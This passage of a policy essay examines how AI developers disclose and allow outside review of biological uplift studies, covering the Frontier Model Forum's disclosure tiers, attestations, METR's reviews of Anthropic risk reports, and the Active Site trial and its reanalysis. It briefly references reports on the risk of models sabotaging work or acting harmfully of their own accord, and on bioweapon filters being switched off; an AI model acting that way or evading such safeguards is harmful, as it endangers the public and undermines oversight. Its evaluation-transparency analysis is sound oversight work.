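The public tier includes the research question, general design, participants' expertise, method of analysis, main findings and limitations. Detailed methods and full threat models (accounts of who might attack and how) go to trusted networks, which can include government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and important contractors. The private tier is for training data, private test sets and specific ways to exploit a model. Only people who need this information to manage the risk, such as the developer's own staff or a national security agency, should see it. A developer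 can share an exploit more widely after fixing the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months.

The Forum doesn't go through an uplift study part by part, so some of the placements below are inferences from its general rules.

| Part of an uplift study | Likely tier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' expertise and experience with AI | Public | Listed, though a developer may be vaguer if the results are alarming |
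| Group sizes | Public | Not listed, but the Forum wants reports to note concerns about statistical power |
| Average scores, including the control group's | Public | Listed as necessary for interpreting the results |
| Analysis plan | Public | Listed, except for details that point to dangerous capabilities |
| Full study protocol, with task and rubric | Trusted networks or private | The Forum names uplift studies as a case where detailed methods should not be public |
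| Each participant's data | Trusted networks or private | Not listed |
| Transcripts | Private if they show how to exploit the model, otherwise trusted networks | Not listed |

If developers followed the public tier, readers would get much of the information they now lack. The Forum wants studies with human participants to report how the participants performed, because readers need this information and it probably doesn't add to the risk. The Forum also asks for enough detail on the analysis that readers can assess it critically, which they can't do when a report uses "±" without defining it.

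The Forum leaves the developer to decide which tier each detail belongs in and whom to trust. It doesn't propose that anyone check the choice of tiers, and it doesn't ask for a list of what the developer withheld. If the results are worrying, the developer may also move several public items, including the main findings, to a more restricted tier. If a model has crossed a capability threshold, the Forum accepts that the public may learn little more than the overall level of risk. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they would give the public much less detail about alarming studies than about reassuring ones.

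According to the Forum, some experts argue that developers should publish more when they claim that a model lacks a capability, because there is less to misuse and outsiders need the details to check the claim. Anthropic makes such a claim when it says that its models fall short of CB-2. But it already treats these models as having CB-1 capabilities, so a transcript in which the model fails to help experts with a novel weapon might still help a beginner with a known one. The experts' argument therefore supports publishing the design and scores of such a trial, but not its transcripts.

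Members of an expert network don't necessarily get access to unpublished details. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a group of people from organisations in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that develop or run biological tests of AI models. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, invites the members and doesn't publish their names. Members may discuss only public information, and may not share private data even if it is anonymised. This rule is understandable in a group that spans rival countries, but it means that nobody can show the group an unpublished rubric. The group plans to write a shared reporting template, which could at least improve what developers publish.

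The Frontier Model Forum called its tiers preliminary, and its *Publications* page, which lists issue briefs up to July 2026, doesn't include a newer version.

### Attestation by an independent body

STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard for benchmarks, lets a developer leave a sensitive detail out of its system card without losing marks if it shows the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. The developer has to confirm in the card that it shared that detail, and the independent body provides an attestation, a public statement about what it saw. Under the Forum's tiers, by contrast, readers may never learn that the detail exists or whether any outsider has seen it.

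Reed and colleagues say that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations such as government institutes. For those developers, an attestation might require only another paragraph in the card. An institute may be more reluctant than the developer, because it would be lending its reputation to a test it didn't run.

McCaslin and colleagues don't specify what an attestation must include. A developer might therefore satisfy the rule with a one-sentence statement that an institute has "reviewed the methodology", from which readers would learn almost nothing.

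A brief search found no human uplift study that a developer had reported under the Forum's tiers or with an attestation of this kind, though it could easily have missed one inside a long system card. Attestations may be rare even for benchmarks. Reed and colleagues graded three system cards under rules that let an attestation earn credit, and none got credit for an example question, so evidently none had an attestation covering one.

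### A redacted report with an attestation

Suppose beekeeping were so dangerous that the company couldn't publish its task. It reports that it recruited 200 adults who had never opened a hive and randomly assigned 100 to each group. The control group averaged 20 points and the AI-assisted group 24, a difference of 4 points with a 95% interval of 0 to 8. The company says it decided beforehand that an uplift below 10 points would be harmless, and concludes the model is safe to release. It redacts the task, the rubric and the transcripts.

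In a statement added to the report, a government institute says that it received the analysis plan before the first session and that the published analysis follows the plan. Its experts read the task and the rubric. They consider the task a fair test of what a beginner would have to do, and they found that the rubric gives few marks for things anyone could write. They also read 20 of the 100 transcripts, chosen at random, and saw no refusals.

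Readers can check the group sizes and the interval themselves. If they trust the institute, they can also stop worrying that the company set the 10-point limit after seeing the results, or that the redacted task had nothing to do with bees. They can also be fairly confident that refusals didn't hide much of the model's ability. If the model had refused requests in ten of the 100 transcripts, a random sample of 20 would have missed all ten only about 10% of the time.

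The institute didn't watch the sessions, so it can't say whether people in the control group used chatbots on their phones. It read documents but not the data, so it could have missed a calculation error or an improper exclusion. It also doesn't know whether the company ran an earlier study and shelved it. The attestation confirms only when the company chose its limit, so a reader who thinks an uplift of 8 points would be dangerous has no reason to change their mind.

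Readers also can't tell what would have happened if the institute had found a serious fault. The statement appears in the company's own report, so the company could have left it out and still published the redacted trial. Outsiders couldn't then have told whether the company had ever asked for an attestation. The institute could prevent this by agreeing with the company at the start that it will publish its findings itself, whatever they are.

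## Review by outsiders who see unpublished material

The institute in the beekeeping example could vouch only for what it had looked at. How much outside reviewers can find depends on what the developer shows them. They may see only the public text, or they may read the unredacted report, examine the data and question the staff, or watch the study as it runs.

| What reviewers do | Errors they can catch | Errors they can miss |
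|---|---|---|
| Comment on the public text | Thresholds out of reach, groups that are too small, conclusions stronger than the figures | Anything the developer left out |
| Read the unredacted report | An unsuitable task, a rubric with many easy marks, redactions without a good reason | Mistakes the developer made while writing the report, and studies it never mentions |
| Examine the data and ask questions | Wrong averages, improper exclusions, misreported answers | Events that nobody recorded |
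| Watch the study | Cheating, coaching, unequal conditions | A poor design that was already settled, and selective reporting afterwards |

One kind of access doesn't replace another. A reviewer who attended every session but never saw the final analysis could miss a wrongly calculated average that a statistician with the spreadsheet would quickly find.

### Commenting on the public text

Anyone can comment on a published system card without the developer's permission, as Ho and Berg did when they pointed out that Anthropic's 5× level of concern could not be reached.

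The outside reviewers who assessed the Mythos 5.1 card in September 2026 also worked from the public evidence. They accepted that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but they questioned how Anthropic had tested it. In one automated task, which involves modelling and designing biological sequences, human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a budget of one million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The reviewers put the price of those tokens at $50 and an expert's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that the people had received two to ten times the model's resources. (Those prices alone give six to fifteen times, so the reviewers may have made some allowance for the processor.)

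The reviewers suspected that the budget was too small, which would make the model's score understate its ability, but they couldn't confirm this. They asked Anthropic to raise the budget, show how the score changes with it, or justify the current level. They also couldn't tell exactly how many experts had taken part in the human evaluations.

Outsiders who see only published material are least able to judge studies with human participants. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks were the only biological tests whose reported results outsiders could clearly interpret, because example questions are usually available. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. By that measure, Anthropic's testing was the hardest of the three to judge from its model cards, partly because the company had run other kinds of tests too.

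### Reading the report without its redactions

Some of Anthropic's risk assessments have a public version with passages removed and a full version for selected readers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the risk that Mythos Preview might act harmfully of its own accord, omits text that might help someone misuse a model, or that might reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic planned to show the removed text to some external reviewers and ask each of them whether the redactions were appropriate. Footnotes mark where Anthropic cut something to protect intellectual property.

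METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has read reports of this kind. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and other materials for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6. The unredacted text contained five passages that the public version lacked.

This much access to an uplift study would let outsiders answer several questions that Anthropic's summaries leave open. A reviewer who read the full rubric for the 2025 planning trial could say how many marks nearly everyone would earn, and so whether those marks made the 2.5× ratio artificially low. A biologist could judge whether the task resembled the hard part of a real attack. Neither would have to publish anything an attacker could use.

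But a developer can withhold evidence without redacting anything, by leaving it out of the report. METR found this when it reviewed another Anthropic document, the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the overall danger from its models, including how well its safeguards work. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on specific redactions in that section, but the section relied heavily on unpublished tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave these out. A reviewer who had read only the unredacted report would have known little more than the public did.

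### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic shared some of that evidence with METR, and the result shows what outside reviewers can uncover by asking questions. The evidence was about a survey, not an uplift study, but the two have similar weaknesses.

Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. The model scored too well on most of the relevant automated tests for them to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that "none of the participants believed" the model met that threshold.

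Readers of the system card for Opus 4.6 could already see that five of the 16 had first answered differently. Anthropic had followed up with the five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic then told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It had counted this person among those who thought the threshold unmet, on the grounds that they were "clearly answering something different". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's statement was inaccurate, because after the follow-up 15 people had said the chance was below 50% and one had not directly answered.

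The inaccurate sentence was in the public text, and only the records behind it showed that it was wrong. Reading the unredacted report would therefore not have exposed this error.

METR found a bigger problem in the list of survey questions. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 45% chance and someone who saw a 0.1% chance would have picked the same option, so all 16 could have chosen it while thinking the risk was substantial. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

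The wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff could see from the survey's title and opening line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher safety level, and one table of questions was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, so it would not have corrected anyone who misread the question in the other direction. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had received only summaries of the conversations.

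METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was substantially automating any dangerous field of science. Without this outside evidence, METR would probably have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the problems as critical.

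A reviewer of a weapons study could rely much less on that kind of evidence. When a developer is first deciding whether to release a model, there are no months of public use to examine. People planning an attack also try not to leave public traces, whereas a laboratory that had automated its research would probably publicize it. If an uplift trial is weak, the reviewer may have little other evidence to use.

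### The same questions for an uplift study

Anthropic's case that its models fall short of CB-2 depends largely on experts' ratings, which can go wrong in the same ways as the survey. A reviewer could ask to see the exact wording of the rating scale and check whether its lowest grade covers both "useless" and "somewhat useful". They could also ask which experts, if any, Anthropic went back to after seeing their grades. The transcripts for Mythos 5.1 might show why the three chemists disagreed so widely. Perhaps the one who saw no uplift had asked the model very little, or the other two were easily impressed.

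With participants' scores, a reviewer could check how exclusions affected the result. Suppose 30 people in the beekeeping company's AI-assisted group average 50 points. The company excludes five of them, who averaged 80, for ignoring the instructions. They may have scored well because they used the model in ways nobody had foreseen. The remaining 25 average 44, and the measured uplift falls from 30 points to 24. If the company reports on only those 25 people, even someone who reads the unredacted report won't be able to tell that anyone was excluded. A reviewer with the full list of recruits would see that five scores were missing and could ask what those people had done.

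A reviewer who asks whether the company ran any other studies has to trust the answer, unless a register or the contractors' records can confirm it. The question is still useful, because an employee who would leave an awkward study out of a system card may be much less willing to deny that it took place when asked directly.

### Watching the study, or reading the plan first

METR examined its evidence after Anthropic had collected it. By then nobody can repair a bad question or find out whether a participant cheated.

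An observer can catch people in the control group using AI. Suppose each of the 30 people in the beekeeping control group works in a separate supervised session, and six of them use a chatbot on their phones. An observer who attends ten sessions chosen at random has a 93% chance of being present for at least one of the six. The observer might not notice the phone, and people may behave better when they know someone is watching, so the observer should also check device logs. In Anthropic's protocol trial of 2026, participants could spread 16 hours of work over several days. If they worked unsupervised, an observer would have seen little, and logs or an anonymous survey afterwards would have been more useful.

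Someone has to read a study's plan before the study starts, because an observer who arrives after recruitment can't fix a badly chosen task or add participants. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose giving this job to government AI institutes, such as those in Britain and the United States. Developers would deposit their plans in a restricted archive, and independent experts would review the methods before data collection began. The archive would keep the plans from attackers but let legitimate auditors consult them later.

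The deposit would establish the date of the plan, as in ordinary preregistration. The review could catch faults that would remain even if the developer followed the plan faithfully, such as Anthropic's 2025 threshold for concern, which was impossible to reach.

The reviewers would have to look closely at what the developer counts as a worrying result. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety, and give a ratio of 5× as an example. A fivefold effect is so large that even a very small trial could detect it. Suppose a control group averages 15 points, individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the model raises the average to 75. A trial with four people in each group would detect that more than 99% of the time, which satisfies the recommendation. If the model only doubled the average, to 30,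 the same trial would miss the effect nearly four times out of five. Reviewers would therefore protect the public more by questioning the choice of 5× than by checking the sample-size calculation.

Early review also saves the developer work. Adding an answer option to a survey takes almost no effort before anyone has filled it in, and finding 40 more biologists is much easier while the contractor is still recruiting.

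### Who may publish, and what becomes public

METR reviewed the Risk Report under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from METR's text, and METR could have told readers about any redactions, but Anthropic made none. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR says it aims to let the company make redactions but not veto publication in future.

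Anthropic didn't use its veto, and METR's published review was unflattering. An unused veto can still matter, because reviewers who know that a company can block their work may soften it, and readers can't tell whether they did. But the arrangement let METR say publicly, throughout, that it was reviewing the report. This made suppression harder, because people would have asked why if no review had appeared. The institute in the beekeeping example had no such protection.

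Reviewers also have to decide what to do about errors that the developer agrees to correct. METR wrote an original review of the 27 April version of the report and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. The updated review drops two objections, including the one about the employee who never directly answered. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original. How often reviewers find mistakes is evidence about a developer's reliability. If METR had published only the updated review, Anthropic's text would have been more accurate, but the public would have had less reason to suspect Anthropic's other summaries.

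In an earlier pilot, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR says it saw drafts with and without redactions and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. This probably improved them, but a reader of the finished report would need METR's account of the process to learn that an outsider had prompted any of the changes.

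### Who pays and who chooses

People who know enough to review a biological uplift study often work with the companies they would be reviewing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has reported on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports. The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card think a review needs, at a minimum, an assessor who sees all the unpublished data behind the company's decision, gets answers to follow-up questions and states a conclusion publicly, and they cite SecureBio's report for this standard.

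SecureBio has several sources of income, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). Its AI team licenses tests to several leading developers, assesses models for them before release, and supplies material they use to remove dangerous biology from training data. It also has a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a contract with CAISI, the American government's AI institute, and a part in a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

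These ties could bias a review. An organisation that sells biological tests has a reason to be gentle with a customer whose licence it hopes to renew, and to recommend more biological testing. SecureBio may also have to judge evidence from its own products, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all cited its benchmarks in their model cards or risk frameworks. Having many customers and funders helps, because no single company can threaten its survival.

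Barring everyone with such ties would exclude many people who understand the evidence. A reviewer without ties would be more independent, but might not notice that a task avoids the difficult part of the work. METR says it lacks expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It didn't review the two sections on chemical and biological weapons in the February Risk Report, and it didn't investigate deeply whether automated AI research would give early warning of automation in those fields. A sensible compromise might be to pair a subject expert who discloses every payment with a statistician who has no dealings with the industry.

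An AI developer's power to choose its reviewers may matter more than the fact that it pays them. A developer that arranges its own reviews can replace a reviewer whose questions it dislikes. Drug companies can't take their applications to a more agreeable regulator in the same way, even though their fees fund a large part of the US Food and Drug Administration's reviewing.

### Time

METR took nine weeks to review one section of one report. It officially began on 6 March 2026, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so the review couldn't affect the release. By the time the review appeared, Anthropic had given selected partners Mythos Preview, a more capable model that METR's conclusions explicitly don't cover.

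Outsiders could start reviewing an uplift trial earlier, because Anthropic has run such trials on snapshots saved before the final model was ready. A reviewer could read the plan before recruitment, watch some sessions and receive the scores when the graders finish. The reviewer would then only have to check the analysis and the developer's argument that the snapshot resembles the released model, and might be able to do so in the days before a release.

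A deadline favours the developer unless the reviewers start early. A reviewer with two days can check that a summary matches the spreadsheet, but probably can't read a hundred transcripts or find out why five participants are missing. The published review should therefore state how long the reviewers had and which requests the developer refused or didn't answer in time.

### The data that drug regulators receive

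Like AI developers, drug companies run and pay for many of the studies their products depend on. But the US Food and Drug Administration receives records for each participant and can repeat the company's analysis, which is how it got the full count of heart attacks in the Vioxx trial.

Developers could easily share participant-level data from most uplift studies. In Anthropic's protocol trial, the scores of the control, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview groups would fit in a spreadsheet of 28 rows. With each person's group, total marks, number of critical failures and hours worked, a statistician could calculate the missing averages and intervals, test whether Mythos Preview really outperformed Opus 4.6, and see how much one unusual participant affected the result. These data don't describe any biological method. The protocols and transcripts are far more sensitive, but a reviewer could read them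 on the developer's premises.

The comparison with medicine has limits. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the regulator approves it, so it answers the regulator's questions. Reviewers like METR can't delay a release and depend on the developer's goodwill for each document. Drug trials are also usually large enough for a second analysis to be informative. Reanalysing a trial with six people in the control group would produce the correct interval, but it would still be very wide.

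### Whether the rules would reach an uplift study

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary framework that contains its capability thresholds, requires external review in some circumstances. When Anthropic introduced the current generation of the policy in February 2026, it promised that the reviewers would know AI safety, have reasons to be honest and have no major conflicts of interest. They would see the company's Risk Report with few or no redactions and publish their assessment of its reasoning. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic issues these reports every three to six months.

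The requirement for external review seems to depend on a different danger from the one that uplift trials measure. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's summary table of plans for each capability threshold includes review by at least one "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested external party" for automated research, but doesn't mention external review for CB-1 or CB-2. The section on external review refers to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic also defines using the automated-research threshold. A model meets that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has dramatically accelerated, probably because of automated AI research. On this wording, a model could apparently reach CB-2, and help a team build a novel weapon, without triggering a compulsory external review.

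Anthropic has allowed more review than this. METR examined the February report even though Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4.6 was neither able to fully automate research nor very close to it. Since April, version 3.2 of the policy has also let the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust request external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The Trust can appoint members of Anthropic's board, and its own members have no financial stake in the company. Its power to approve reviewers partly addresses the worry that Anthropic would pick lenient ones.

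The Trust had not used that authority when Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the Trust should at least use it next time. Anthropic's 186-page report did include a review by the company's own model, Claude, which raised one of Mowshowitz's concerns about the alignment evidence. A model may well find real faults in an argument, and faster than a person could, but this review can't replace an outsider's because Anthropic trained the reviewer and published its findings inside the report under review.

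An outsider would have had plenty to examine in the chemical and biological section. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes its headline from a lapse described there and calls it the most serious matter in the report. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the lapse itself, but readers have no independent account of whether it did so fully, or of the other evidence in the section.

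Even a compulsory review might not cover the human studies. Anthropic promises reviewers access to the Risk Report, but it describes its uplift trials mainly in system cards. A reviewer could read an unredacted Risk Report, find one sentence about a trial, and have no right to see the participants' scores. For the review to cover the trial, the policy would have to give reviewers access to the evidence behind each claim, including data from any study with people.

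The state laws discussed earlier require less. California's SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the developer could use them only for benchmark testing, report this accurately, and share nothing about its human trial. Under the European Union's code of practice, a developer that chooses other methods has no uplift study for anyone to review. A rule could close this gap by requiring developers to disclose, for each human study that supports a safety claim, whether anyone outside the company saw the plan, the data or the sessions, and whether they may publish what they found.

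## Replication and reanalysis by independent groups

Even a reviewer who sees every document behind a study can judge only that study. If a developer happened to recruit ten unusually able people, its result would mislead even if its records were in perfect order. Other groups can discover this by running their own study. They can also use the first study's data to investigate new questions.

### Repeating a study and reusing its data

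In a direct replication, another group repeats a study as closely as it can with new participants. A university repeating the beekeeping trial would recruit 60 other adults who had never opened a hive, give them the same two days and the same model, and mark their plans against the same rubric. If the company's 30-point uplift came partly from lucky recruitment, the university would probably find a smaller uplift. But the replication wouldn't reveal a badly chosen task, because the university would use the same task and get the same misleading answer.

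Researchers can also test the same claim with a different design, often called a conceptual replication. The university might ask beginners to keep real hives for a season. If the model helped these beginners, the claim would no longer depend on written plans. If the model didn't help, it wouldn't be immediately clear whether the company was wrong or whether planning a hive and keeping bees alive are different skills.

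An independent group can reanalyze the data from a finished study without recruiting new participants. It can check the calculations, try another statistical method or sort the raw material differently. It might discover that the graders gave high marks to plans that left out an essential part. But if the study had only 20 participants, the reanalysis is limited to the same 20.

### Obstacles to repeating a developer's study

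A brief search of papers, system cards and news coverage up to November 2026 found no direct replication of any developer's uplift study. The search wasn't systematic, and a government institute could have run a replication without publishing it.

Anthropic's 2025 planning trial is a good example of why these studies are hard to replicate. Anthropic hasn't published the task or the rubric, so another group would have to write its own, which would make it a different study. The group would also need Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards, which the public can't get. Newer models have replaced Opus 4, and few funders would pay to learn about an old one. The internet has changed as well, so even Anthropic couldn't give a new control group the search results that were available in May 2025.

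Money is a smaller obstacle for a trial like this, because participants worked for only two days. If the "±13" in Anthropic's summary is a standard deviation, the Opus 4 group led the control group by almost three standard deviations, and a replication with five people in each group would very probably detect a lead that large. Checking whether the ratio is really below 2.8× would take many more people. Each group would need about 120, instead of nine, for a 95% interval around 2.53× to stop at 2.8×.

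Laboratory trials cost far more. A researcher who helped run the largest one, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and took four people's dedicated work for over a year. Companies launched four frontier models during the trial. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so nobody could repeat such a trial before a release.

A developer could remove several of these obstacles by lending the task and rubric to a government institute under a confidentiality agreement and letting the institute's participants use the original model snapshot on the developer's servers. Without such help, independent groups have written their own tasks and tested the same general claim in other ways.

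### Active Site's laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe a trial by Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory skills. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five harmless tasks that together resemble much of the work of making a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

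Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models included Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, the two that Anthropic had tested in its planning trial. Safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges, were off. Participants got two newer models partway through, so the result reflects a mix of older and newer models.

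The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Active Site guarded against many of the errors that make a model look weaker than it is. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The groups worked in separate spaces on study laptops, and the control group's laptops blocked AI tools. Four people in the control group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. Twelve people in the control group and 13 in the AI-assisted group dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as not completing the tasks. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

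The trial's main weakness is that so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI-assisted group would complete the core tasks. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had forecast 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because only 6.6% of the control group succeeded, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI (to about 12% completing the tasks) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%).

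Whether the trial rules out a large effect depends on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so even the doubling that the researchers had planned for (40.4 ÷ 18.8 = 2.15×) fits the data. For the difference, a rough calculation gives a 95% interval from about −9 to 6 percentage points, which excludes the 22-point gain they had expected. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a post about the trial, expresses some confidence that there was no large effect, which seems right for the difference but premature for the ratio.

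Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing how few people had succeeded. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Other results also suggest a benefit. On the task with the clearest difference, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059 in a one-sided test for improvement), and people with AI finished about six days sooner. Across the tasks, the researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them a larger share of people with AI reached the step. No single result is strong evidence, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several outcomes, but a modest benefit explains the whole pattern better than no benefit does.

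Readers know far more about the conduct of this trial than about any developer's. Active Site registered its main outcome before participants started, and its full analysis plan before anyone had linked the results to the groups. It also disclosed its later changes. For example, after the sessions had ended but before the results were linked to the groups, it cut the pass mark for one core task to a fifth of the original level. It published the plans and the analysis code, but its list of public material doesn't include participants' data or their conversations with the models.

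The trial was independent of any single developer but not of the industry, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, funded it along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Given those funders, it is probably the laboratory study that Anthropic said in 2025 it was co-sponsoring. It is probably also the outside trial in the Future of Life Institute's entry for Google DeepMind, since Active Site used to be called Panoplia Laboratories.

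### What the notebooks revealed

Some people took Active Site's result to mean that novices fail because they lack hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, examined these explanations using the trial's records. They reconstructed what participants had done and when, and read the participants' lab notebooks and conversations with the models.

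They started with a part of the work that participants did entirely on a computer. In one of the core tasks, participants had to choose the right materials from a list and a method for combining them before doing anything by hand. A model ought to be useful here because the choice takes no manual skill.

According to the trial's original coding, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 finished the task, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the bench. But the coding counted a request as correct if it contained the right items, even if it also contained wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see which materials each person had used in their last attempt. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination and another four had the right materials but the wrong method.

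| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Original coding | After re-coding |
|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose wrongly | 4 | 31 |
| Chose correctly but didn't finish the task | 44 | 17 |
| Finished the task | 12 | 12 |

Among people with a workable choice, the success rate at the bench rises from 21% (12 of 56) to 41% (12 of 29).

These choices could strongly affect the trial's main result. Completing the core sequence required passing this task, and only 12 people in the AI-assisted group passed it. So no more than 16% of that group could have completed the sequence, however much the models helped with everything else. This was also the only one of the five tasks in which the AI-assisted group succeeded less often than the control group.

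Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice in the conversations, which suggests that the models were responsible for much of the problem. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that people with AI made their first request for materials sooner than the control group did, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, one of the trial's researchers said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Participants' poorly written prompts also contributed, because the mid-2025 models handled them badly.

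Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as a possible upper value, because people who had chosen wrongly might also have failed at the bench. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable choice and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. But the people who chose correctly may have been more careful than the rest, in which case the true number would be lower.

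Using the last attempt could also exaggerate the models' mistakes. Someone might choose correctly, fail because of clumsy handling, conclude that the choice was wrong and switch to a worse one. The re-coding would count that person as having chosen wrongly. Coding every attempt would show how often this happened. A reader would also need the same figures for the control group to work out how much the models' mistakes reduced uplift.

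### Whether newer models still make these mistakes

Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models avoid several of the serious mistakes that misled participants in the trial and depend less on well-written prompts. The researchers therefore think future trials could find more uplift.

A model that avoids those mistakes can still be an unreliable planner. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a benchmark from October, tests models on planning complete laboratory procedures. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the protocol-development tasks. With ten attempts at each of the 50 tasks, it still failed to solve 14. Its failures rarely came from missing basic knowledge. Many plans were nearly right, with errors that an experienced biologist would have caught on a routine check but a beginner might miss. Ten attempts would also help a beginner much less than the figures suggest, because they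 would have to recognise which plan was right.

The reanalysis doesn't change the trial's 5.2% and 6.6%, which remain fair evidence about novices using the models of mid-2025. But it weakens the argument from the trial that a lack of manual skill will go on protecting the public as models improve. According to METR's post, several experts lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat after seeing the trial's result. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged once respondents had seen the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Anyone who lowered an estimate because hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle now has a reason to raise it part of the way back.

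Nobody could have discovered this from a page in a system card, or even from Hong and colleagues' long and unusually open paper, because the figure of 56 was accurate under the coding rule that produced it. People drew the wrong inference from that figure, and correcting that error required the notebooks.

The reanalysts had ties to the trial. Hong and colleagues thank two of the four for their help, and another SecureBio researcher sat on the committee that decided who had attended enough sessions to count in a secondary analysis. These ties don't seem to have softened the reanalysis. A sceptic might suspect the opposite bias, since SecureBio's work depends on concern about AI and biology. Another group could settle this by coding the notebooks again, if Active Site gave it access.

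### Scale AI and SecureBio's study

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much more uplift on tasks done entirely on a computer. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, ran the study with SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley. Participants answered questions from eight biology benchmarks and spent up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those with AI could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

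The 57 participants were split between two study designs. Ten people without a scientific background worked on written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Each person was therefore compared with themselves, which removes differences in ability between the groups. The other 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and programming experience, did long computing tasks. Most completed only one, either with AI or without.

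Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI outperformed experts who had only the internet. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the researchers intended to give novices ample time, so extra time may explain part of the novices' lead.

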